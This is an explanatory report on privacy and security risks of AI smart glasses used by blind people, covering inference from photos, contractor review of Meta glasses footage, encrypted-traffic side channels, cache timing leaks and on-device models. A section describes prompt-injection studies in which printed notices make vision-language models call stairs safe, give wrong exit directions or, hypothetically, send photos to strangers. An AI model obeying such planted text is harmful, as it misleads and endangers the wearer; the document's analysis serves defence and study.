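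First-person video can reveal personal details about the wearer, even though it rarely shows more of them than their hands. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models could learn about camera wearers from their video. Without special training, general-purpose models recovered attributes such as identity, gender and race with roughly 70% to 80% accuracy. The gender result is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would be right about half the time.

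The questions tell a company something as well. Somebody who regularly asks which bottle is the shampoo is probably blind.

### A month of harmless pictures

Suppose the wearer at the kitchen table avoids photographing mail, medicines or faces. On Monday morning, the wearer asks whether a bag of coffee is decaf, and part of a bus stop is visible through the window behind it. On Tuesday at 8:40, the wearer asks which bus has just pulled up. Half an hour later, the wearer asks which elevator button is for the third floor, and a panel beside the buttons lists a diabetes clinic on that floor. That evening, the wearer asks how much sugar is in a yogurt. On a Tuesday three weeks later, the same bus and elevator appear in the wearer's images again.

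A privacy filter that looked for bank cards and faces would pass all of these pictures. Their dates and times show that the first and last pictures of most days come from the same kitchen, which must be the wearer's home, and the bus stop and route number could narrow its location to a few streets. The Tuesday trips reveal a routine, including a morning when the home may be empty. The clinic and the yogurt suggest diabetes, although the wearer could be accompanying a relative. One photo of a metformin bottle would make the diagnosis much more likely.

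Having many pictures also makes up for unreliable location guesses. If a model has a 20% chance of placing an outdoor picture within 1 kilometer of where it was taken, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is that close is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Pictures from around one home share many of the same clues, so the guesses are not independent and the real chance is lower. But if guesses are mostly either very close or badly wrong, as Zhang and Cheng found, the correct ones should cluster around one neighborhood while many of the others scatter, which would help a person pick them out. Grainge and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even limited location records can be enough to reconstruct or predict a person's movements.

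A determined stalker could afford to locate one person's photos this way. Shi and colleagues' method costs about 17 cents per photo with Gemini-3-Flash, or about $630 a year for ten photos a day. A company with millions of users probably could not justify spending that on each of them, but asking a model a single plain question costs much less, and the company would need to locate only a few photos to find a user's home.

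The company that holds the wearer's account can link pictures most easily, because the account ties them together. If the app maker removes the account details, a model host would have to recognize the same kitchen or window view across separate requests. That is harder, but Jiang and colleagues' work suggests that pictures by one person can have similarities that software detects.

These experiments measured what models can infer when a researcher asks them to. They do not show that a model asked to read a pill bottle also works out the wearer's address, or that a company later goes back to the image to find it. There is much less evidence about what companies actually infer. Meta's assistant may infer a general location to answer a question, and Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalize content and ads, while excluding topics such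 as health and religion from ad targeting. None of the companies behind these services is publicly known to compile records of wearers' homes, routines or illnesses from their pictures.

If a company analyzed images for more than the wearer's question required, outsiders would have difficulty detecting it, because the analysis would run on the company's own servers and need not affect the answers wearers hear. A company that keeps a photo could also analyze it later with a newer model.

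## Who can see the images once they arrive?

Employees or contractors look at some of the pictures that wearers send, usually to improve the AI and sometimes to investigate abuse. Companies call this human review, and it also covers users' sound and text. A wearer cannot tell from the spoken answer whether a person will later look at the photo.

### Why companies want people to look

A model learns to recognize pill bottles from many pictures in which data annotators have marked them. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* describes annotators drawing boxes around objects and labeling images, video and speech. Annotators also grade the AI's answers. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that contractors rate whether Meta AI's answer about a picture was useful or accurate, and that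 Meta uses the ratings to improve later answers.

Meta gives similar reasons for having people listen to recordings. In its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company says that a reviewer can check whether the glasses played the next song when the wearer asked for it, and that people are particularly good at spotting requests that a machine is likely to misinterpret.

Software now does part of the labeling. For SAM 3, a Meta model that outlines objects in pictures, other models drafted outlines that human and AI annotators then corrected, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. This makes annotators faster, but human annotators still see the pictures they correct.

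Blind people have their own interest in human review. Their photos are more often blurred or cut off than sighted people's, and a model trained mostly on sighted people's photos may fail on them. Be My Eyes, announcing an initiative to make AI models more inclusive, credits blind people's "feedback and data" with convincing OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of faces. Ending all human review would therefore probably leave blind users with worse answers, but a company can get the same help from people who have agreed to give it, as Aira does with the testers who let it share their Project Astra recordings.

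### How a picture reaches a reviewer

Meta and its contractors may review a picture taken with Meta's glasses once the wearer asks Meta AI about it. According to UploadVR, they do not look at photos that stay in the phone's gallery. When the feature started in early 2024, the wearer had to say "look and tell me" to take a picture. Late that year, Meta let the assistant decide from the question whether it needed a picture. This made the feature easier to use, but it also made the assistant much more likely to take a photo nobody had asked for when the glasses mistakenly detected "Hey Meta".

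Some of these interactions then go to contractors. Neither Meta's glasses policy nor its voice notice states what share is sent or how the company selects those interactions. Software blurs faces and license plates before contractors see the images. Meta changes the pitch of voice recordings, which disguises the speaker but not a name or address the speaker reads aloud.

Reviewers may see some of a frequent wearer's pictures even if the company reviews only a small share of all pictures. A wearer who asks about ten pictures a day sends 3,650 a year. If the company picked one in 1,000 at random, the chance that a reviewer would see at least one of them within a year would be 97%. At one in 10,000, it would be 31%. If 4% of the pictures contained private content, as in the VizWiz photos that came with a question, the chance that a reviewer would see a private one within a year would be about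 14% at the higher rate and 1.4% at the lower. A company that chose pictures that were difficult for its model, instead of choosing at random, might pick blind people's photos more often.

Filtering also conflicts with the purpose of the review. The reviewer has to read a prescription to grade whether the AI read it correctly. Filtering can blur a relative's face in the background without affecting this check, but it can't blur the label.

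### What the annotators in Nairobi saw

The best evidence of what reviewers see comes from Kenya. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation on 27 February 2026 into Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company that labeled data for Meta. Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom reported the story, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). They spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026) and ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. They also interviewed former Meta employees in the United States.

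Sama's annotators were supposed to label things like plants and vehicles, but they told the reporters they had also seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, bank cards, and wearers watching pornography. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said. Another thought the people using the toilet did not know the camera was on, or they would not have been recording. According to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, one man's glasses kept recording in a bedroom and filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing.

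The annotators also read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered properly. The Decoder reports that some of these conversations were about crimes, protests and sex. A reviewer can therefore read a wearer's question even without receiving the picture.

The blurring did not always work. Annotators said they could sometimes see faces that the software should have hidden, and a former Meta employee confirmed that the algorithms sometimes miss faces, especially in difficult lighting. This is one of the firmer findings because sources at two companies agree on it. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* later stated that nobody had anonymized the footage, but that contradicts the people the newspapers interviewed.

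To prevent leaks, Sama banned phones, put cameras throughout the workplace and had workers sign extensive confidentiality agreements. These measures make it harder to copy a picture of someone undressing, but the annotator still sees it. They also make it risky for workers to tell anyone outside that the filter has failed.

Meta confirmed to reporters that, to improve the glasses, it sometimes has contractors review what people share with Meta AI. It said it filters this data first "to protect people's privacy". *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reports that Meta also said contractors review only content that users choose to share. Meta's UK terms for its AI services disclosed that review could be "automated or manual (human)", but when the BBC asked about the contractors, Meta sent a link to a set of terms without identifying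 the relevant part.

The people in the footage may not have knowingly chosen to share it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told the newspapers that users may not realize the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant. According to Meta's voice notice, the company stores accidental recordings until its systems detect the mistake and delete them. The glasses' camera light faces away from the wearer, so a blind person who has forgotten to end a live session gets no warning from it.

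Accounts of the case also differ on whether wearers had opted in. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) attributed the footage to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Meta's policy does not support this. The choice offered during setup covers "Additional Data", such as statistics on how people use the glasses, while the policy separately allows Meta to use photos and voice recordings from Meta AI to improve its products. UploadVR likewise found that users could not opt out of the review. A wearer who declined everything optional could therefore still have had photos reviewed. Meta later let users opt out of training on visual data from the glasses, according to *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, September 2026).

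Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against workers who had spoken out. The Next Web reports that Meta did not respond. Whatever Meta's reason, annotators at other contractors now have a strong incentive to keep quiet.

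### How much the investigation proves

The investigation leaves little doubt that contractors saw intimate footage. Several workers described it, a former Meta employee confirmed that the blurring sometimes fails, and Meta did not dispute that people review what users share with its AI.

How often this happened is unknown, and vivid testimony is a poor way to estimate it. Meta reported selling about 7 million pairs of its glasses in 2025. If each pair's wearer asked about one picture a week, contractors reviewed one picture in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of the reviewed pictures showed somebody naked, contractors would see 364 such pictures a year, about one a day. That would be enough to give a group of annotators plenty of disturbing stories, even though 99.9% of the pictures they reviewed contained no nudity. The true figures could be much higher or lower, and only Meta and its contractors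 are in a position to know them.

It is also unclear how some of the footage got there. UploadVR blames accidental activation, which could explain a single unwanted photo but is a less likely explanation for the bedroom video, unless the glasses were running a live session the man had forgotten about. The wearers' countries are uncertain too. Sunglass Hut's sheet for shop staff gives 27 May 2026, three months after the investigation, as the start date for Meta's use of EU interactions to improve its AI. If that is accurate, the clips probably came from outside the EU.

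None of these accounts identifies a wearer as blind. Blind people are a small minority of Meta's customers, so most of the footage probably came from sighted people. A blind wearer who asks many questions a day would still face a higher risk than a sighted one who mostly takes holiday photos, because only pictures sent to Meta AI are eligible for review.

Regulators may have learned more than the public. The British and Irish data protection authorities wrote to Meta with questions, but the British one, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later refused a request to release its correspondence with the company (ICO, *IC-487988-F4L7*, 2026). Lawsuits could also reveal internal documents. Two customers filed one in March, and Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, reported a new one in September.

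### What other companies do

Human review is common among AI assistants, and companies today differ mainly in whether they ask users for permission first. In 2019, Bloomberg reported that contractors for Amazon had heard intimate bedside conversations through Echo speakers, and The Guardian reported much the same about Apple's Siri. Apple then began asking users for permission before people reviewed their Siri conversations, according to UploadVR.

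| Service | Who may look | What the user can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri | Reviewers, for users who agree | Opt-in since 2019 |
| Google's Gemini | Contractors, for some interactions | Opt-out |
| Amazon's Alexa | Contractors, for some recordings | Opt-out, which Amazon added in 2019 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | A limited number of staff and service providers | Opt-out for training, but not for abuse investigations |
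| Meta AI on glasses | Contractors for images and transcripts, trained reviewers for voice | Opt-out from training on visual data, since September 2026 |
| Be My AI | The AI provider may use photos only to answer; Be My Eyes also stores them | Deletion on request |
| Aira's Access AI | An Aira interpreter, when the user asks for a check | The user starts the check |
| Envision's Ally | Unclear, since the main privacy policy predates Ally | Unclear |

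The two kinds of service are not fully comparable. The general assistants' rules mostly cover speech and text, while blind people's questions usually come with a picture. Aira's human check also has a different purpose, because the interpreter looks at the photo to help the person who sent it.

Be My Eyes makes the strongest promise about photos. It states that its AI provider does not store photos or questions and uses them only to produce the answer. The promise does not cover what Be My Eyes itself keeps. In a summary of its policy, the company states that it processes and stores Be My AI images in the United States. In a message to users, its founder, Hans Jørgen Wiberg, listed photos and their AI-generated descriptions among the company's data, along with account details and video from calls. He said the company has significant data on the lives of blind people. This data could help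 make AI work better for them, but it would also include images of many people's mail and medicines.

### When three firms handle one photo

A user of Siri or Meta AI mainly has to understand one company's rules. When the device, app and model come from three different companies, each company sets its own terms and can employ its own reviewers.

The terms that cover an image can change from one request to the next on the same pair of glasses. If a wearer asks Meta AI to read a pill bottle, Meta's terms apply, including those on human review. Sunglass Hut tells its staff that each product's own policies apply to whatever users share with it, so if the wearer shows the bottle to a Be My Eyes volunteer, the picture falls under Be My Eyes' terms. Meta may still record how often and for how long the wearer uses Be My Eyes, and it receives the spoken command if the wearer opens the app by voice.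 Opting out in Meta's settings has no effect on what Be My Eyes does.

The app maker also has to tell users what the model host does with their images, and it can get this wrong. In *Be My Eyes and privacy*, a May 2024 discussion on AppleVis, a site for blind users of Apple products, one user compared the privacy policy and the FAQ on Be My Eyes' website. The policy said that the AI provider might train on users' images, while the FAQ said that OpenAI did not. The FAQ also said that Be My Eyes stored images for review during the AI feature's test period. The current policy rules out training by the provider.

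The host's consumer terms may not apply to images sent through another company's app. OpenAI has by default trained on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but not on data that business customers send to its models through their own apps. The same photo of a bank statement can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether a person uploads it to ChatGPT or to an app built on the same model. An app's user normally has no contract with the host and relies on the app maker to negotiate good terms and notice if the host breaks them.

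One advantage of splitting the work is that each firm may know less, because the app maker can withhold account details from the host. But a host that cannot connect a photo to a person also cannot tell that person who has looked at the photo, or find it if they ask for it to be deleted.

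## How could an outsider get at the images or the questions?

The service sends a wearer's pictures to model hosts and reviewers, but an outsider has to find a weak point in the glasses, the phone, the network, the server, or the scene in front of the camera. Researchers have found weaknesses in all of these, mostly in laboratory tests. Real incidents have usually involved simpler failures, such as a database that a company left open.

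### The glasses and the link to the phone

Glasses usually talk to the phone over Bluetooth, a radio link with a range of roughly ten meters. When the two devices pair, they agree on a secret key that encrypts what they send each other. *Stealtooth* (2025) describes a way to replace that key without the owner noticing, by abusing the automatic pairing that many products use. The attack worked without special hardware. The researchers tested it on ten commercial devices, including headphones, earbuds and speakers from Sony, Anker, Google and Xiaomi. An extended version could intercept or change the data passing between the two paired devices.

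The paper does not name glasses among the products, but glasses that play sound the way a headset does may have the same flaw. If they do, an attacker could hear the question and the spoken answer, though photos might stay hidden if the app encrypts them separately. The attacker would have to be close by, where people can often hear the wearer ask the question aloud anyway.

A stolen or borrowed pair poses a different risk. In November 2026, pamoutaf (2026) described in *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses* how she ran her own code on Meta glasses borrowed from her brother-in-law. Without opening the frame, she obtained the glasses' software from an update and searched it for weaknesses, as *Hacking Meta’s Smart Glasses* (List, 2026) also explains. *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code* (Arntz, 2026) says her method got past a safeguard meant to block unauthorized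 software, though not easily. Pamoutaf reported the flaw to Meta and accepted a reward.

She did this work as research, without attacking a user, and had the glasses for weeks. The people best placed to repeat it on a blind wearer's glasses are therefore those who live with the wearer. A controlling partner could alter the glasses and put them back, and the wearer might never find out. An ordinary thief would probably gain more from the phone, which may hold the photos, the history of questions and a logged-in account. A strong screen lock is the main protection for the phone.

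Someone nearby could also try giving the glasses a spoken command. *AuthGlass* (2025) reports that researchers have rarely studied the security of voice control on smart glasses, although Rokid's glasses already allow payments by voice. The missing protection is a check that the voice is the wearer's and does not come from a loudspeaker.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Between the phone and the server, the usual encryption, TLS, hides the content of each message but not its size or timing. This kind of leak is called a side channel. AI services are unusually exposed because they stream their answers, sending each token (a word or a piece of one) as soon as the model produces it, often in its own packet. The common forms of TLS add a fixed number of bytes to whatever they encrypt, so a packet carrying "itchy" is one byte longer than a packet carrying "rash". Somebody watching the connection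 can subtract the fixed part to get the length of each token.

Lengths alone leave many possibilities. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) count, for example, nearly 800,000 grammatical ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and then a five-letter noun. They narrowed these down by training a language model to translate sequences of lengths into English. The model used each sentence it had guessed as context for the next. It also learned from sample answers by the targeted assistant, whose stock phrases ("Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for...") are easy to recognize.

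The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 53%. It inferred the topic of 28% when the questions came from subjects outside the training data. Weiss and colleagues also captured real traffic from their own sessions with OpenAI and Microsoft services. They inferred the topic from the opening of an answer 30% to 53% of the time on the services people use directly, but only about 18% of the time on OpenAI's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

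The researchers told the affected companies in early 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to messages sent over six weeks. The usual fix was padding, which adds filler of random length to each packet.

Padding hides word lengths, but an eavesdropper may only want to know the topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or trained software to recognize one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They worded a question about it in 100 ways and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, the software scored above 98% on a scale where 100% means that it ranks every money-laundering question above every other question.

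An eavesdropper using this for mass surveillance would find it hard to pick out a rare topic without many false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected what would happen if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, the same number as before, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. The test behind this projection was small, however. Their percentages imply that it included about 2,300 ordinary questions, and a single false alarm among them would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to about 4%. They advise reading the projection conservatively.

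Watching one known person is much easier. Suppose one in 20 of a wearer's questions is about medicine, and the software catches a fifth of those while raising one false alarm per 2,300 nonmedical questions. About 96% of its alarms would be correct. The owner of a home or office network is well placed to do this, and may be someone the wearer knows.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes, but on a model that was hard to protect, each one lowered the classifier's score by only a few points.

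| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Answers arrive less smoothly |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. The researchers judged that padding probably made the attack too weak to be a practical risk, at least with current techniques. OpenAI and xAI fixed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or never answered.

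### A question about a medicine

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to home use. They wrote about 10,000 medical prompts, each describing symptoms and asking which disease on a list fitted best, and then tried to identify the disease from encrypted traffic. Their software picked the right one of ten diseases in 98% of conversations with DeepSeek's chatbot and 73% of those with GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

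They also recovered roughly 80% of the text of the medical prompts and 65% of the answers, averaged over several measures of similarity. Those figures probably overstate how well the attack would work on a real wearer. The prompts all followed one format, so some of the text would be right whatever the disease, and a real wearer's questions would not be limited to ten illnesses.

Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of building an AI app and found full protection in only one. Only the largest companies padded their traffic, and most apps built on another company's model could not easily do so. If an app maker's server relays the answer, padding by the model host protects only the connection between the two companies. The app maker has to protect the connection to the wearer's phone, which anyone running a café's Wi-Fi can watch.

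In the pill bottle example, the drug's name is probably fairly safe. Lisinopril, amlodipine, omeprazole, sertraline and metoprolol all have ten letters, and they treat conditions as different as heartburn and depression. A short reply such as "take one tablet twice a day" also gives the software little to analyze, while a long answer about side effects gives it far more. Some services may turn the answer into speech on the server and stream the sound, which would hide word lengths but still show roughly how long the answer was. An eavesdropper is therefore more likely to learn that the wearer asks about diabetes than which tablets are on the table.

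Newer work suggests the leak persists. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (September 2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six kinds of question with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Their accuracy in identifying which of ten models had answered was 97.7%. But they ran open models on their own server and used only ten prompts for each kind of question. Their categories, such as summarizing and writing code, are also much broader than categories that separate one illness from another.

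### What the size of a picture reveals

All four of these network studies used text questions. A photo is so much larger than a question that an eavesdropper could tell how many pictures a wearer sends and when. A compressed photo of a crowded shelf is also larger than one of a blank wall, so the eavesdropper might guess the kind of scene from the size, but probably not what the scene contains.

*Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026) describes a related leak on computers that run a VLM themselves. Some models cut a picture into tiles according to its shape, so a square image produced five tiles and a tall one three. The square image took about 2.3 times as long to process, and another program on the same computer could identify the shape every time from how long the processor was busy. When it also measured activity in the processor's memory cache, it could often tell dense pictures such as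 X-rays from sparse ones such as text documents.

This matters less for glasses, whose photos usually all have the same shape. The attack also needs a malicious program on the machine that runs the model, so it is a concern for phones that process pictures themselves but does not help someone listening on the network.

### Guessing another customer's prompt

A model has to process a whole prompt before it can produce the first word of its answer. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an app's standing instructions, so servers cache the results of processing that text and reuse them for the next prompt that starts the same way. The answer then starts sooner.

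If customers share a cache, response times can reveal what someone else wrote. An attacker sends a guess and measures how quickly the answer starts. A fast start means someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and the attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) demonstrated the attack and found that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI shared caches at the time. In *InputSnatch* (2024), researchers ran 100 trials with a 70-billion-parameter model on their own server, and the response times for cached and uncached prompts never overlapped.

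Commercial services are noisier than a private server. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the server is. *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026) showed that delaying the attacker's answer, so that it looks as if nothing was cached, does not stop the leak, because the time saved also speeds up other requests in the same queue. An attacker with a few ordinary accounts can measure the saving there, but needs a brief moment in which no other customer's request arrives. Giving every user a separate cache stops this kind of leak, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, but the server then has to repeat the work that sharing would have saved.

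Photos are poor targets for this attack. The attacker's prompt has to match the victim's exactly from the start, and two camera photos are practically never identical. If the photo comes before the question in the prompt, the attacker can't recover the question either. If the question comes first, an attacker could guess it, but caching a dozen words saves so little time that the signal would be weak. Shared caches pose a greater risk to people who paste long, predictable documents into a chatbot than to wearers asking short questions about photos.

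The cached data is more useful to someone who can read it directly. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) points out that servers keep the numbers a model computes from a picture, both to answer follow-up questions and in logs for debugging and billing. These numbers can outlast the request, and companies tend to guard them less carefully than the model's output. Because they can contain recoverable information about the picture, an intruder might recover part of a photo after the company has deleted the file.

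### Databases left open

Data has already leaked from AI companies and their suppliers. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of its developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. The copied data did not include conversations.

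In January 2026, WIRED reported that anyone with a Google account could log in to a website run by Bondu, which makes a stuffed AI toy that talks, and read about 50,000 transcripts of the toy's conversations with children. This is the closest case to assistive glasses, because the toy also records speech and relies on AI models in the cloud. The transcripts leaked from Bondu's website, not from the companies that supplied the models.

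Researchers found and reported the DeepSeek and Bondu leaks, so it is unclear whether criminals copied anything. None of the three cases exposed photos from glasses, but they show that an intruder may not need to break encryption or attack the model, because companies and their suppliers store readable copies in places that are easier to reach. A small app maker that holds years of blind users' photos could make the same mistake as Bondu.

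### Instructions hidden in the scene

The remaining route is prompt injection, in which a model takes text or imagery in its input as an instruction that its user never gave. A VLM receives the wearer's question and photo together and can't reliably tell the wearer's words from words in the picture. Text in the scene can therefore work as a command, and an attacker can put it there with a printed sign, without breaking into anything.

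In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Meta's glasses. They placed printed misleading instructions in indoor scenes, took more than 200 photos while wearing the glasses, and gave the photos to 12 models. In one scenario, a visually impaired person asks whether the way ahead is safe, and a notice near a staircase tells the model to describe the floor as flat. In another, a notice beside an exit sign tells the model to give the opposite direction. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for six of the models, with and without a filter that Li and colleagues built.

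| Model | Stairs called safe | With filter | Wrong exit direction | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15% | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 54% | 8% |

Each percentage appears to rest on about 26 photos, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are strange. Gemini 3 Flash was never fooled about the stairs but gave the wrong exit more than half the time, while GPT-4o did the reverse. A company that tested its model on only one of these tasks could easily conclude that the model was safe.

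The attacks succeeded less often from farther away. Averaged over all the tasks, their success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B was 67% at one meter and 29% at two and a half, while against GPT-4o it dropped from 26% to zero. Dim light and an oblique angle made less difference. But a wearer who wants to know what a sign says will usually walk up to it.

Li and colleagues gave the photos to the models directly, without the instructions and safety checks that a real app may add. *Evil Vizier* (2025) tested the live Meta AI assistant on Ray-Ban glasses by changing the physical surroundings, and reported that the attacks worked as proofs of concept. Its researchers also asked everyday questions, such as how to wash dishes, while the glasses faced a scene with a hidden hazard, and the assistant failed to recognize the danger. They suspected that Meta's assistant was vulnerable because its model was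 weaker than OpenAI's. Li and colleagues found, however, that larger models were generally easier to fool, so better models may not solve the problem. Both papers describe staged tests of models older than the best ones on sale in late 2026.

### Why a blind wearer is less likely to notice

A sighted person who hears that the floor is flat can see the stairs. Li and colleagues also found ways to fool sighted wearers, using notices in a language the wearer can't read and ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. A blind wearer can't see even an ordinary printed notice.

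The wearer may not be able to tell from the answer that an attack has happened. In the exit test, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without mentioning that it came from the printed text. The wearer would then hear a plain, confident statement, with no phrase such as "a notice here says" to give them a reason to doubt it.

Other aids limit some of the harm. A white cane will usually find the top step even if the glasses give a wrong answer, but it can't check an exit direction, a price or the description of a person, all of which a blind person might ask AI glasses about. The most likely attacker may also have a less sinister motive than making a blind person fall. For example, a shop could print text that makes assistants praise its products, which wouldn't affect anyone who reads the shelf by eye.

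The same trick works on digital images. When Li and colleagues added text beneath ordinary pictures on a computer, the success rate was as high as 96%. Blind people ask AI apps to describe pictures that others send them, so a stranger can send a doctored image in a message without being anywhere near the wearer.

The filter in the table finds text in the photo, uses a small language model to score how much each piece looks like a planted instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones before the photo reaches the main model. It cut most attack success rates by more than 80%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive blurring can remove useful information, which would harm blind people most. For example, the filter might blur a sign that says "Wet floor, use other door" because it is an instruction, even though a wearer who asks for help finding the way in needs to hear it.

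### When the assistant can act

If an assistant can only talk, an injected instruction can at worst make it give a false or offensive answer. But many assistants can now do more. Meta's glasses can send messages and place calls by voice, and Rokid's can make payments. If the model that reads the scene can also use those functions, a printed notice could try to make it send the last photo to a stranger or read out a private message. The wearer might hear a normal answer to their question and not know that the assistant had done anything else.

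Asking for confirmation before every message or payment is a good defense, and a spoken question such as "Send a photo to this number?" is as clear to a blind person as to a sighted one. But the app's own software has to take the details from the pending action, because injected text may also influence a confirmation written by the model.

An app can also limit what the model can access. Reading a label does not require access to the wearer's contacts or bank account, so the app can withhold both until the wearer asks for something that needs them. A hostile notice on the medicine shelf could still make the glasses misread the dose, which is dangerous, but it could not make them send the photo to anyone.

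## Can the model run on the wearer's own devices?

Human reviewers, open databases and eavesdroppers put a wearer's pictures at risk mainly because the pictures leave the wearer's own devices. Running the model on hardware the wearer owns removes most of these risks. It does not protect against misleading signs, because a local model receives the same image of a planted notice as a cloud model does.

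Inference can run in the glasses, on a nearby phone or laptop, or in the cloud. The glasses have too little battery and memory for a general-purpose VLM. The cloud has the largest models, but even a server designed so that its operator can't read the data has to receive the picture. Local-first designs, which run inference on the wearer's own devices by default and make the cloud optional, therefore usually put the model on the phone or laptop. Several of the blind people Sharma and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of on-device processing.

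### How to make a model smaller

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits per parameter. A model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 16 gigabytes, twice the total memory of many phones. Developers can train a model with fewer parameters, which needs less memory and runs faster but makes more mistakes.

They can also store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values a parameter can take from 65,536 to 16, so the software rounds every parameter to a much coarser scale. The eight-billion-parameter model then takes up about 4 gigabytes. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, measured how rounding affects the accuracy of a text model with 1.7 billion parameters. At 16 bits it answered 71% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while three common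 four-bit versions answered 63% to 65% correctly. The margin of error was about five points.

For a given amount of memory, a large model with heavy rounding usually outperforms a small one without it. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rounded to three bits predicted text better than a 360-million-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits, although the two files were similar in size. This advantage disappeared below three bits.

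Processing a smaller picture saves time more than memory. A VLM turns a picture into tokens, as it does words, and must process them all before it starts to answer. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 460-million-parameter VLM. One enlarges a 512-by-512-pixel picture and turns it into 1,088 tokens, and the other, Flash, keeps the original size and uses 64. On a Google Pixel 9 phone, Flash cut the wait for the first word from 138 seconds to 6.1, while the average score on 17 tests fell only from 62.3 to 61.4.

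### OpenGlass, with a laptop nearby

The most complete test of a local-first system for blind people is *OpenGlass* (Li and Yao, July 2026), which put a cheap camera module on a pair of glasses and ran everything else on a gaming laptop. After the wearer asks a question, the laptop transcribes it and requests one photo from the camera over Wi-Fi. It shrinks the photo from 1280 by 720 pixels to 896 by 504, then gives the photo and question to MiniCPM-V 4.5, a VLM with about eight billion parameters. Four-bit storage lets the model fit in the 8 gigabytes of memory on the laptop's graphics card. The laptop speaks each sentence aloud as soon as the model produces it.

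Li and Yao collected 120 frames with this camera, some deliberately blurred or dark, and paired each with a request. They gave an answer 2 points if it was correct and useful, 1 if it was partly right or a safe refusal, and 0 if it was wrong or unsafe. In a safe refusal, the system says it can't tell and suggests a next step, such as taking another picture. They compared their system with two cloud models, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

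| Measure | OpenGlass | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for speech | 993 ms | 2,065 ms | 4,927 ms |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest 5% | 1,780 ms | 7,293 ms | 11,475 ms |
| Answers that began within 2 seconds | 97.5% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Average score out of 2 | 1.325 | 1.408 | 1.425 |

At first sight the local system is two to five times as fast and almost as good. Both halves of that claim need qualifying.

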